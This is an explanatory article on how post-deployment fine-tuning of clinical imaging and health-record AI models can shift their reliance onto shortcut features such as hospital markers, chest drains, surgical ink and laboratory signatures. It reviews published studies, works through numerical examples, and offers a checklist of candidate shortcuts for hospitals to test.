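# Monitoring changes in the features clinical AI models rely on when they are fine-tuned after deployment

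## Fine-tuned clinical models and the features they rely on

A clinical AI model is software that uses a patient's data to estimate something relevant to their care, such as the chance that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or the risk that a patient in intensive care will develop sepsis. Image models use the pixels of a scan or photograph, while records models use entries in an electronic health record, such as laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses and drugs. Companies sell many of these models as medical devices, and an outside body usually has to assess them before hospitals may use them. That body is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and one of several independent organisations called notified bodies in the European Union.

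Developers train such a model on examples with known answers, called labels, instead of writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A large image model can have tens of millions of weights. Most of the difficulty with updated models arises because the procedure measures only how well the outputs match the labels and does not specify which properties of the image should produce that match.

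Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. It needs far fewer examples than training from scratch because it starts from weights that already work. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of 705 studies, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by how much of the model changes. Developers can train only a new output layer, some of the original weights, or all of them. They can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, most commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

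How much of a model is retrained affects its accuracy. In *GreenRFM* (2026), researchers retrained a CT-scan model on data from a new hospital. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Training only a new output layer, with the other weights frozen, gave an AUC of 0.768, while fine-tuning the whole model gave 0.821. A model trained only on the new hospital's data scored 0.804.

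### How fine-tuning reaches a model already in use

A model that stays fixed tends to become less accurate as patients, scanners and clinical habits change, but updates used to be rare. In January 2024, five radiology societies wrote in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that every AI tool with regulatory approval was static and that no hospital could tune one locally. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. Cost is one reason. In Europe, an update can trigger a whole new assessment, so makers often leave the model as it was, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues point out in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026). Updating has since become easier, at least in the United States,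 where FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how a maker can have stated changes authorised in advance.

A manufacturer can train one new version of a model and send it to every customer, as with an ordinary software update. Any fault in the new weights then reaches every customer at once.

Fine-tuning can also fit the model to a single hospital. A draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), calls this "localization", meaning retraining on local data rather than picking settings from a range that the maker has already validated. Localization can take little data. *Comparing the performance of a deep learning-based lung gross tumour volume segmentation* reports that a Dutch model for outlining lung tumours did less well on Indian patients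 than on Dutch ones. After the model was fine-tuned on fewer than 100 Indian cases, its results on new Indian patients improved significantly, and its results on a Dutch reference set did not change significantly. If a maker did this for every customer, ten hospitals could be running ten different models under one product name. Healthcare Dive, reporting on an earlier version of the FDA's guidance, noted that makers should state whether a planned change will be the same on all devices or will vary by site.

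Hospitals sometimes fine-tune models themselves. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* describes how a hospital could adapt another centre's sepsis model with about 1,000 of its own cases, perhaps a few months of records. Such updates can improve performance. In *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, a model that uses patient records to detect infections after surgery performed significantly better at two academic hospitals after the researchers updated it with each hospital's data. However, models that hospitals train themselves can receive less oversight. Under EU rules, a device that a hospital makes and uses itself can, on certain conditions, skip the assessment that a commercial device must pass. Freyer and colleagues worry that a proposed reform would let such devices stay in routine use for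 ten years after a commercial equivalent appears.

The last route is an update to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that other companies build on. Many newer devices are built on one. When the supplier releases a new version, the device's own layers receive different inputs from those they were trained on, even though neither the hospital nor the device maker has retrained anything. IMDRF lists degraded performance after changes in third-party models among the risks of AI devices, and advises makers to check a supplier's version history and update frequency.

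"Retraining" can mean either fine-tuning an existing model or training a new one on an enlarged dataset without keeping the old weights.

### Features, shortcuts and reliance

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use. On a chest X-ray, a lung opacity (a pale patch where healthy lung would look dark) is a feature, and so is a letter printed in the corner of the film. Features in a health record include a rising lactate level and the fact that someone ordered a lactate test in the middle of the night.

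A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no sound clinical link to the disease. For example, if the ward with the sickest patients has a scanner that prints its own marker on every image, the marker predicts lung disease only because it identifies the ward. Researchers have documented a range of shortcuts in clinical models, but mostly in models as first trained rather than in models fine-tuned after release.

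Whether a feature counts as a shortcut is partly a clinical judgement. Phuntsho and colleagues observe that the scanner or hospital may correlate with real differences in how ill patients are or why a doctor referred them, so removing all such information from a model could remove something useful.

We have to look inside a model to see what it does with a feature. An image model processes its input in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. These numbers are the model's representation of the input. The final layer turns them into the estimate that the doctor sees.

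A model encodes a feature when information about that feature can be read out of the model's representation, whether or not the output depends on it. Researchers usually measure encoding by freezing a trained model and training a small new output on top to predict the feature. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* used this method to predict patients' ages from three chest X-ray models, one for collapsed lung tissue, one for fluid around the lungs and one for any abnormality. The average error was between 11.3 and 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everyone and 6.4 years for a model trained end to end to predict age. The disease models therefore carried some information about age without being trained to, though far less than the images contain. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found the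 same for age, race and sex, and extended the result to models for eye and skin disease. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a chest X-ray foundation model encoded more information about such attributes than three experienced radiologists could tell from the same images.

A model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and all else stays the same, which is a stronger property than encoding the feature. One test is to erase the printed marker, leave every other pixel alone, and see whether the estimate changes. The read-out experiments don't establish reliance, because a model can encode information that never affects its output. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a model may encode a patient's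 characteristics, and that it remains unclear how to establish that it uses them. Finding the marker in an updated model's representations is therefore a reason to test for reliance, but it does not show that the model relies on the marker.

### Drift in the model, the data and the results

"Drift" has several meanings in the literature on deployed models, and an update can cause one kind without the others.

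Representational drift is change in how a model represents the same inputs from one version to the next. In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) measured it in MedSAM, a foundation model that outlines structures in medical images. They fine-tuned the model on photographs of skin lesions in six ways, then ran the same images through the original and each new version and compared the representations layer by layer. They scored the outlines by Dice, which measures overlap from 0 to 1. With LoRA applied to the whole model, the average score rose by 0.021 on skin lesions and fell by 0.176 on breast ultrasound and mammograms, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Losses on the breast images correlated with drift in the layers near the output (roughly 0.7 to 0.8), but hardly at all with drift in the layers that first process the image. The authors treat their significance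 tests as descriptive only because the comparisons share images and starting weights.

Drift of this kind is not in itself a fault. In *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026), the versions that performed best after fine-tuning were those whose deeper layers had changed most. The number of trained weights does not reliably predict the amount of drift. Full fine-tuning of MedSAM adjusts 93.7 million weights and LoRA trains 4.4 million, but *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports matched comparisons on other image sets in which LoRA changed the representations more than full fine-tuning did.

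Data drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or patient population while the model stays the same. The standard example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which altered who was in hospital and what illnesses they had, while the sepsis models in use there remained the same.

Performance drift is a change over time in how often a model is right. For example, a model has drifted if it raises false alarms for 5 in 100 healthy patients one year and 9 in 100 the next. Data drift is a common cause, but updates to the model can also cause it, and the change may not show up in the AUC, the usual summary measure of performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of intensive-care records in which repeated updates could raise the false-alarm rate while the AUC looked stable.

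Anyone who counts false alarms can at least detect that case, but a change in the features a model relies on may not show up in its results at all.

### Two models with the same score

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 chest images, 500 from diseased patients and 500 from healthy ones. A printed marker appears on 450 of the diseased images and 50 of the healthy ones. Model A relies on the lung's appearance and is right 90% of the time on both diseased and healthy images, with or without the marker. Model B uses only the marker, classifying every marked image as diseased and every unmarked image as healthy.

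| Images | Number | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with marker | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Diseased, no marker | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Healthy, with marker | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Healthy, no marker | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both models classify 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly. The usual breakdown into sensitivity and specificity does not distinguish them either, because each model correctly identifies 450 of the 500 diseased patients (90% sensitivity) and 450 of the 500 healthy ones (90% specificity).

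The two middle rows show how Model A and Model B differ. They cover the 100 conflict cases, the images in which the marker and the true diagnosis disagree. Model A gets 90 of these right and Model B gets none. But conflict cases are only a tenth of the test set, and Model B gets all of the other 900 images right, so the two models have the same overall accuracy.

If both models are moved to a hospital where staff print the marker on half of the diseased images and half of the healthy ones, Model A's accuracy stays at 90%. Model B is right about the 250 diseased patients who have the marker and the 250 healthy ones who lack it, or 500 out of 1,000, which is no better than chance. In general, when the two groups are the same size and the marker appears on a share *p* of diseased images and a share *q* of healthy ones, Model B's accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2. At the first hospital, that is (0.9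 + 1 − 0.1)/2, or 90%. The formula includes nothing about the lung, so Model B's accuracy depends entirely on how staff use the marker, which they could change at any time without telling anyone.

A read-out experiment might not distinguish the models either, because Model A could encode the marker even if the marker has no influence on its answer.

Suppose Model A is the version in use and Model B is its update. The test report would show 90% accuracy before and after the update, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Yet the update would have changed the answer on 180 of the 1,000 images, all of them conflict cases, correcting 90 of Model A's mistakes and making 90 new ones. Testing at an outside hospital would reveal the switch only if that hospital used the marker differently. Such testing is also far from routine, as Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation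 in only 173 of their 705 studies.

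## Documented shortcuts that a check should cover

The conflict cases for Models A and B were easy to count because the example recorded which images carried the marker. A hospital that has never noticed its marker can't count such cases, so anyone checking an update needs a list of features the new version might rely on. Published reports of shortcuts are the best place to start. The best-known reports date from 2018 to 2024 and concern models as first trained. Later work has mainly added reports on foundation models, especially in pathology.

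### Hospital and scanner signatures

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

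The combined AUC of 0.931 is misleading. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score can be higher than both because AUC compares pairs of diseased and healthy patients, and in nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the diseased patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model could rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

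A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right were a strong clue. But cropping out the corners would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

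The researchers tested whether pneumonia models exploit such differences by building five sets of 20,000 patients. Every set had a pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on Indiana's. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana's figures are imprecise because it had only 39 pneumonia cases, but all four unbalanced sets showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning a deployed model on pooled data from hospitals with different disease rates would create the same conditions.

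Fine-tuning for a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from a ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images manually.

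*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) is a study of 23,602 hip X-rays and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled each one, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and the priority of the order. Networks given only the image could identify the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and could often predict whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only the hospital facts known when the X-ray was taken, without the image, detected fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

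The researchers then retested the image model on groups in which patients with and without fractures resembled each other. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding the hospital facts lowered it to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than chance. Another team's hip-fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of test, though that team had fewer variables to match on. Hip-fracture models evidently need not rely on hospital circumstances.

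COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Several groups had trained them on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector with 408 positive images, drawn from journal articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They trained another on two collections from the same region of Spain, which they expected to differ less. A later version of the work, in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), gives AUCs of about 0.99 for both detectors on images from their own sources, but 0.70 and 0.76 on each other's images.

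The team also edited images to see what would change the model's answer. When they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose about a million-fold. Of 1,000 random patch swaps, only a handful had a larger effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results show that the model relied on the marker and the patient's position, but because they come from individual images, they don't show how often either changed a diagnosis.

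Testing at other hospitals exposed much of the networks' reliance on shortcuts, but perhaps not all of it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even in images from new hospitals, where either may also be linked to COVID-19.

Some signatures are invisible. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, looked for them in 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries. They shuffled the contents of each sample, so that an X-ray kept its mix of bright and dark pixels but lost all its anatomy, and then trained models on the shuffled data. These models had an average AUC of 0.73 on shuffled data from the same source and 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere, so most of what they had learned was specific to that source. Models trained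 on the intact data averaged 0.87 on data from the same source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. The results show how much a shortcut could contribute, but not that the models trained on intact data relied on it.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research collection, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. These targets have no medical basis, but the predictions were surprisingly accurate. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the accuracy to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and site markers. The models could also learn the year an X-ray was taken, and when the researchers blocked one such cue, the models learned another. A maker that removes a known shortcut from its training data before an update therefore still has to check for others.

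### Marks of treatment and other findings

A shortcut that works in every hospital is harder to catch. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the chest and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined an existing model trained on NIH chest X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model had missed had no drain, then checked all the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, while the overall figure of 0.87 matched the published result for this type of model.

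The model was therefore weakest on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. The comparison does not fully isolate the drain's effect, because treated and untreated cases may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supplies some of the missing evidence, reporting that models' confidence in pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present. This held in two datasets, in both sexes, and in patients with and without the condition.

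Testing at another hospital would probably not reveal this shortcut, because drains accompany pneumothorax everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that relies on drains could miss emergency department patients who do not yet have one. Fine-tuning on X-rays from a hospital's wards could increase this reliance, because most patients there with a pneumothorax may already have been treated.

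An approved melanoma detector on the European market relied on the violet surgical ink that doctors often use to mark suspicious moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 130 skin lesions with and without ink and ran both sets through the detector. It wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it, which lowered its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as moles, leaving much of the ranking intact. The researchers suspect that ink was more common on melanomas than on moles in the training images.

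Cropping the ink out of the photographs raised specificity to 97.2%, well above that for the unmarked originals, so something else around the lesions may also have been causing false alarms.

One disease can also serve as a shortcut to another. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray editing tool of the same name, describes a test in which researchers added a single abnormality to images with no abnormal findings. Existing models then gave higher estimates for other diseases as well. Some of these links may be reasonable, since a doctor who sees one disease may rightly suspect a related one.

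### Age, sex and race

The earlier read-out experiments found that disease models encode patients' age, sex and race. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, the preprint of *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*), Yang, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether this affects the diagnoses. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models and compared how strongly the models encoded each attribute with how unevenly they missed disease across groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, and 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs. Error rates differed between young and old patients by as much as 30 percentage points.

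Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, which their correlations support but do not prove. Age also has a sound clinical link to many diseases, including hip fracture, so a model that relies on age is not always using a shortcut.

Their results on transfer matter more to a hospital receiving an update. Training methods designed to remove the gaps worked well on data from the original source, but the improvement often did not carry over to data from elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the outside data. One model wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at about the same rate on X-rays from its original source, but on another hospital's X-rays the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women. A developer's fairness results therefore cannot replace a check on the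 hospital's own data.

More recent foundation models have similar problems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, across five public datasets, a chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that the gaps between groups were larger for the model than for radiologists.

### Laboratory signatures in pathology models

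For pathology models, which analyse microscope images of stained tissue, the shortcut is a signature left in the image by the medical centre that prepared the slide. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol among the sources of this signature.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, ran 2,000 small image patches, covering five cancers and five medical centres, through ten public foundation models. For each patch, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly. They counted how many of these neighbours showed the same cancer and how many came from the same centre, added up each count over all the patches, and divided the cancer total by the centre total. If an average patch had 30 neighbours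 with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, for instance, this "robustness index" would be 0.75. A value below 1 means that the model groups patches more by centre than by cancer. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2.

The centre also influenced the mistakes. The researchers classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and examined the misclassified patches. With the Phikon-v2 model, the closest neighbours showing the wrong cancer came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

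Phikon and its successor, Phikon-v2, are a real counterpart to Models A and B. A simple classifier identified the cancer in 82.9% of patches when built on Phikon and 83.0% when built on Phikon-v2, but the robustness index fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Phikon-v2 is a newly trained model, not a fine-tuned copy of Phikon. The index rose for other successors, from 0.88 for UNI to 0.93 for UNI2-h, and from 0.93 for Virchow to 1.2 for Virchow2. A supplier's new release can evidently raise or lower the index.

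Later studies found the same weakness in more models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 foundation models and found none fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks and found nearly the same order each time. This suggests that a device maker could learn something useful about a foundation model's robustness before adopting it.

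The signature can be at least partly removed. Phuntsho and colleagues describe a filter that another researcher applied to UNI's output without changing the model. The filter lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for identifying disease only from 0.982 to 0.961.

### Shortcuts introduced after release

There appears to be no published case of a released clinical model acquiring a new shortcut through fine-tuning. This is weak reassurance, since updates were rare until recently and accuracy figures do not always reveal a new shortcut.

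There is also good reason to think that fine-tuning a model after deployment could introduce shortcuts. The pneumonia and COVID-19 models began as networks trained on everyday photographs, which researchers then fine-tuned on X-rays. Everyday photographs cannot teach a network to associate a hospital's metal token with pneumonia, so the models must have learned that kind of shortcut during fine-tuning. But that fine-tuning was part of development. An update to a working device would start from a model that already detects the disease and would often use far less new data, so the result could be different.

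The closest direct evidence concerns a shortcut that survived further training. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies a component of an image network that reads the text printed in the corners of chest X-rays. This behaviour appeared in 123 images and remained in 121 of them after the whole network was fine-tuned. The overall rate rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, which the paper takes as a sign that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut, although so small a rise could easily be chance. More convincingly, the paper attributes the persistence to corner text correlating with each institution's disease rate, which means that training on the new labels doesn't penalise a model for reading it.

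### A starting list for a hospital

A hospital can look up many candidate features in the image file's header, which stores information alongside the pixels in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. But headers can have gaps. At Mount Sinai, 2,822 of 42,396 X-rays had no label showing whether the scanner was portable. Other features, such as ink, exist only in the picture, so someone has to label them by eye or write software to find them.

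The timing of care is an obvious shortcut to check for in models that use health records. Badgeley and colleagues cite research on laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths. For 68% of those tests, the time when a doctor ordered the test predicted death better than the result did.

No list of shortcuts drawn up in advance will be complete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting test images by recorded attributes misses failures caused by unrecorded image properties. Reviewing a model's errors can reveal new candidates, as it did with chest drains, and so can software that groups images by their representations. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped pneumothorax images this way, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. A hospital could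 use either method to extend the table below, whose last column gives examples of changes that could link a feature to disease in new training data.

| Candidate shortcut | Where to find its label | Local changes that could make it predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or site | Image file header; archive's site code | Pooling data from hospitals with different disease rates; adding a specialist centre |
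| Scanner make and model | Image file header | Buying a new scanner for intensive care only |
| Department or portable scanner | Header; imaging order | Opening a ward for the sickest patients; moving portable scanners |
| Side markers and printed text | Usually only in the image | One department adopting new markers or a new text style |
| Beam direction and patient position | Header for beam direction; often only in the image for position | Imaging sicker patients in bed; a new positioning protocol |
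| Brightness, colour scheme and compression | Partly in the header; scanner software logs | Upgrading the software on one scanner; moving to a new archive |
| Order priority, technician and waiting time | Ordering system; radiology records | A new triage rule; assigning certain staff to urgent cases |
| Date of the image | Header | Adding recent diseased cases to older healthy ones |
| Chest drains and other devices | Procedure notes; radiology report; labelling by eye | Collecting training images mainly after treatment |
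| Surgical ink on skin | Usually only in the image | A clinic starting to mark suspicious moles before photographing them |
| Another disease in the same image | Radiology report; diagnosis codes | Opening a clinic for patients who have both diseases |
| Age, sex and race | Patient record; header for age and sex | A screening programme for one age group; a change in referrals |
| Stain, slide scanner and laboratory | Laboratory system; slide file | Changing stain supplier; sending one type of cancer to another laboratory |
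| Timing of laboratory tests | Time stamps in the health record | A new sepsis protocol that triggers tests automatically |

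## How fine-tuning changes the features a model uses

A new scanner or triage rule can change which features predict disease in a hospital's data, and fine-tuning passes that change on to the model. At each step, the training software runs a batch of labelled images through the model, measures the error, and calculates the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each weight were slightly higher. The software then adjusts every trainable weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. These updates strengthen the model's reliance on any feature that helps to separate the local labels, including shortcuts.

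### How a marker gains weight

Model A from the earlier example relied on the lung's appearance and was right 90% of the time. Suppose it gives a probability of disease of 0.9 when the lung looks diseased and 0.1 when it looks healthy. A hospital fine-tunes it on 1,000 images with the same mix as before, so the marker appears on 450 of the 500 diseased images and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The marker's weight is zero before fine-tuning.

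In such a model, a training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the sum of "label minus output" over all the images that have the feature, where the label is 1 for disease and 0 for health. Of the 450 marked diseased images, 405 get an output of 0.9 and contribute 0.1 each, while 45 get an output of 0.1 and contribute 0.9 each, so together they contribute +81. The 50 marked healthy images contribute −9 in total, which leaves a sum of +72, so the marker's weight rises. For the lung's appearance, the 450 diseased images that look diseased contribute +45 and the 50 healthy images that look diseased contribute −45, so the sum is zero. The first step therefore changes only the marker's weight. If staff had marked half of the diseased images and half of the healthy ones, the marker's sum would also have been zero.

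Training to the lowest possible error gives the marker and the lung equal weight, because each indicates the right answer in 90% of the images. The resulting model, Model C, assigns a probability of about 99% to its answer when the two agree and 50% to each answer when they conflict. In the table, Model C is assumed to choose at random when they conflict.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at this hospital | 90% | 90% |
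| AUC at this hospital | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Conflict cases right, out of 100 | 90 | 45 |
| Accuracy where half of each group has the marker | 90% | 70% |

A developer who checked only the first two rows would conclude that the update had improved the model.

The pull is weaker when the starting model makes fewer mistakes. If Model A were right 99% of the time and gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the marker's total would be about 8 instead of 72. A working device should therefore pick up new shortcuts more slowly than a network that has never seen an X-ray. But developers often update a device because it has started to make mistakes, and those mistakes strengthen the pull toward a shortcut.

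Small datasets from a single site add to the risk. In the example, only the conflict cases limited the model's reliance on the marker. A sample of 100 images would contain about ten of them, and a sample of 20 would have a 12% chance of containing none. The update that adapted a Dutch lung-tumour model to Indian patients used fewer than 100 cases. With so few images, some irrelevant features will also correlate with the labels by chance. Data from a single hospital also contain no images from places where the marker is used differently.

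### Reweighting features the model already encodes

A large network computes many features, and its output layer determines how much weight each one gets. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied the features and their weighting separately, using images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it to tell waterbirds from landbirds, varying how often the background matched the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background.

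| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of images | 38.4% | 94% |

The last column shows that all three networks had learned to recognise the birds about equally well, but they differed in how much the background affected their predictions. The researchers then retrained only the output layer, using a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy on the original mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue there.

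In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) extended this work to other data, including chest X-rays in which drains predict pneumothorax. They compared ordinary training with methods designed to improve performance on small or poorly classified groups. After they retrained every network's output layer on balanced data, none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points. The methods had mostly changed how the networks weighted features, not the features themselves. The X-ray evidence is more limited because the training images had no drain labels, so they could test only a method that balances diseased and healthy cases.

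Retraining only the output layer can also increase a model's reliance on shortcuts, even though its internal features don't change. The frozen layers may already encode many potential shortcuts, such as the patient's age or the hospital's identity. If one of these predicts disease in the data a hospital uses for retraining, the new output layer can give it more weight.

An output layer also cannot always separate the disease from the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used skin photographs in which coloured patches appeared beside 46% of the harmless lesions and none of the cancers. They retrained the output layer on 60 images of each combination of diagnosis and patch, pasting patches onto cancers to create the missing combination. Accuracy on cancers without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%,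 but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, which meant about four times as many false alarms.

Some of that shift may have little to do with patches. Before retraining, the network was about as accurate on cancers with a pasted patch (65.0%) as on those without, so it may have missed cancers mainly because they were rare in the training data. The retraining set had equal numbers of cancers and harmless lesions, which would make any model more likely to predict cancer. Le and colleagues found internal units that responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when one was present. An output layer can only change how much weight such a unit gets, so it can't separate the unit's response to lesions from its response to patches.

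### Changing the features themselves

Full fine-tuning can alter those mixed units, but it can also damage features that worked. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layer on ten image benchmarks. On new images like those used for fine-tuning, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy, against 83% for training only the output layer. On images that differed, such as satellite photographs from other regions, it averaged 59% against 66%.

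One proposed explanation is that the gradient changes a layer only in the directions that the training data cover. In a hypothetical severity score, fluid and scarring in the lung should each add 2 points. An earlier layer already adds the two findings with a weight of 1 each, and a new output layer multiplies the sum by a number that starts at zero. None of the local patients has scarring.

If the developer trains only the output layer, the multiplier rises to 2 and the model scores both findings correctly. Full fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the weight on fluid at the same time, and raising either one raises the score for fluid. With very small steps, the multiplier ends at 1.25 and the weight on fluid at 1.60, which multiply to 2. The weight on scarring stays at 1 because no local patient had scarring, so scarring now scores 1.25 instead of the correct 2. The model scores every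 local patient correctly but underrates scarring in patients elsewhere.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by training the output layer first and then the whole network. Compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, this method was 1 percentage point more accurate on images similar to the fine-tuning data and 10 points more accurate on dissimilar images, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Someone updating a device for the same task would normally keep its trained output layer, and so would start from a point similar to the method's second stage. The risk is greater when a developer adds a new output layer, for example to cover another diagnosis. On dissimilar images, full fine-tuning was more accurate than training only the output layer when the original features were poor or when the images differed very little from the fine-tuning data.

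None of those benchmarks was medical, and the medical evidence is mixed. Phuntsho and colleagues describe an experiment on brain tumour slides in which a fully fine-tuned pathology model and a frozen one performed similarly on local data, but the frozen one did better on an outside collection. Other comparisons in their review favour full fine-tuning, though some did not test the models on outside data.

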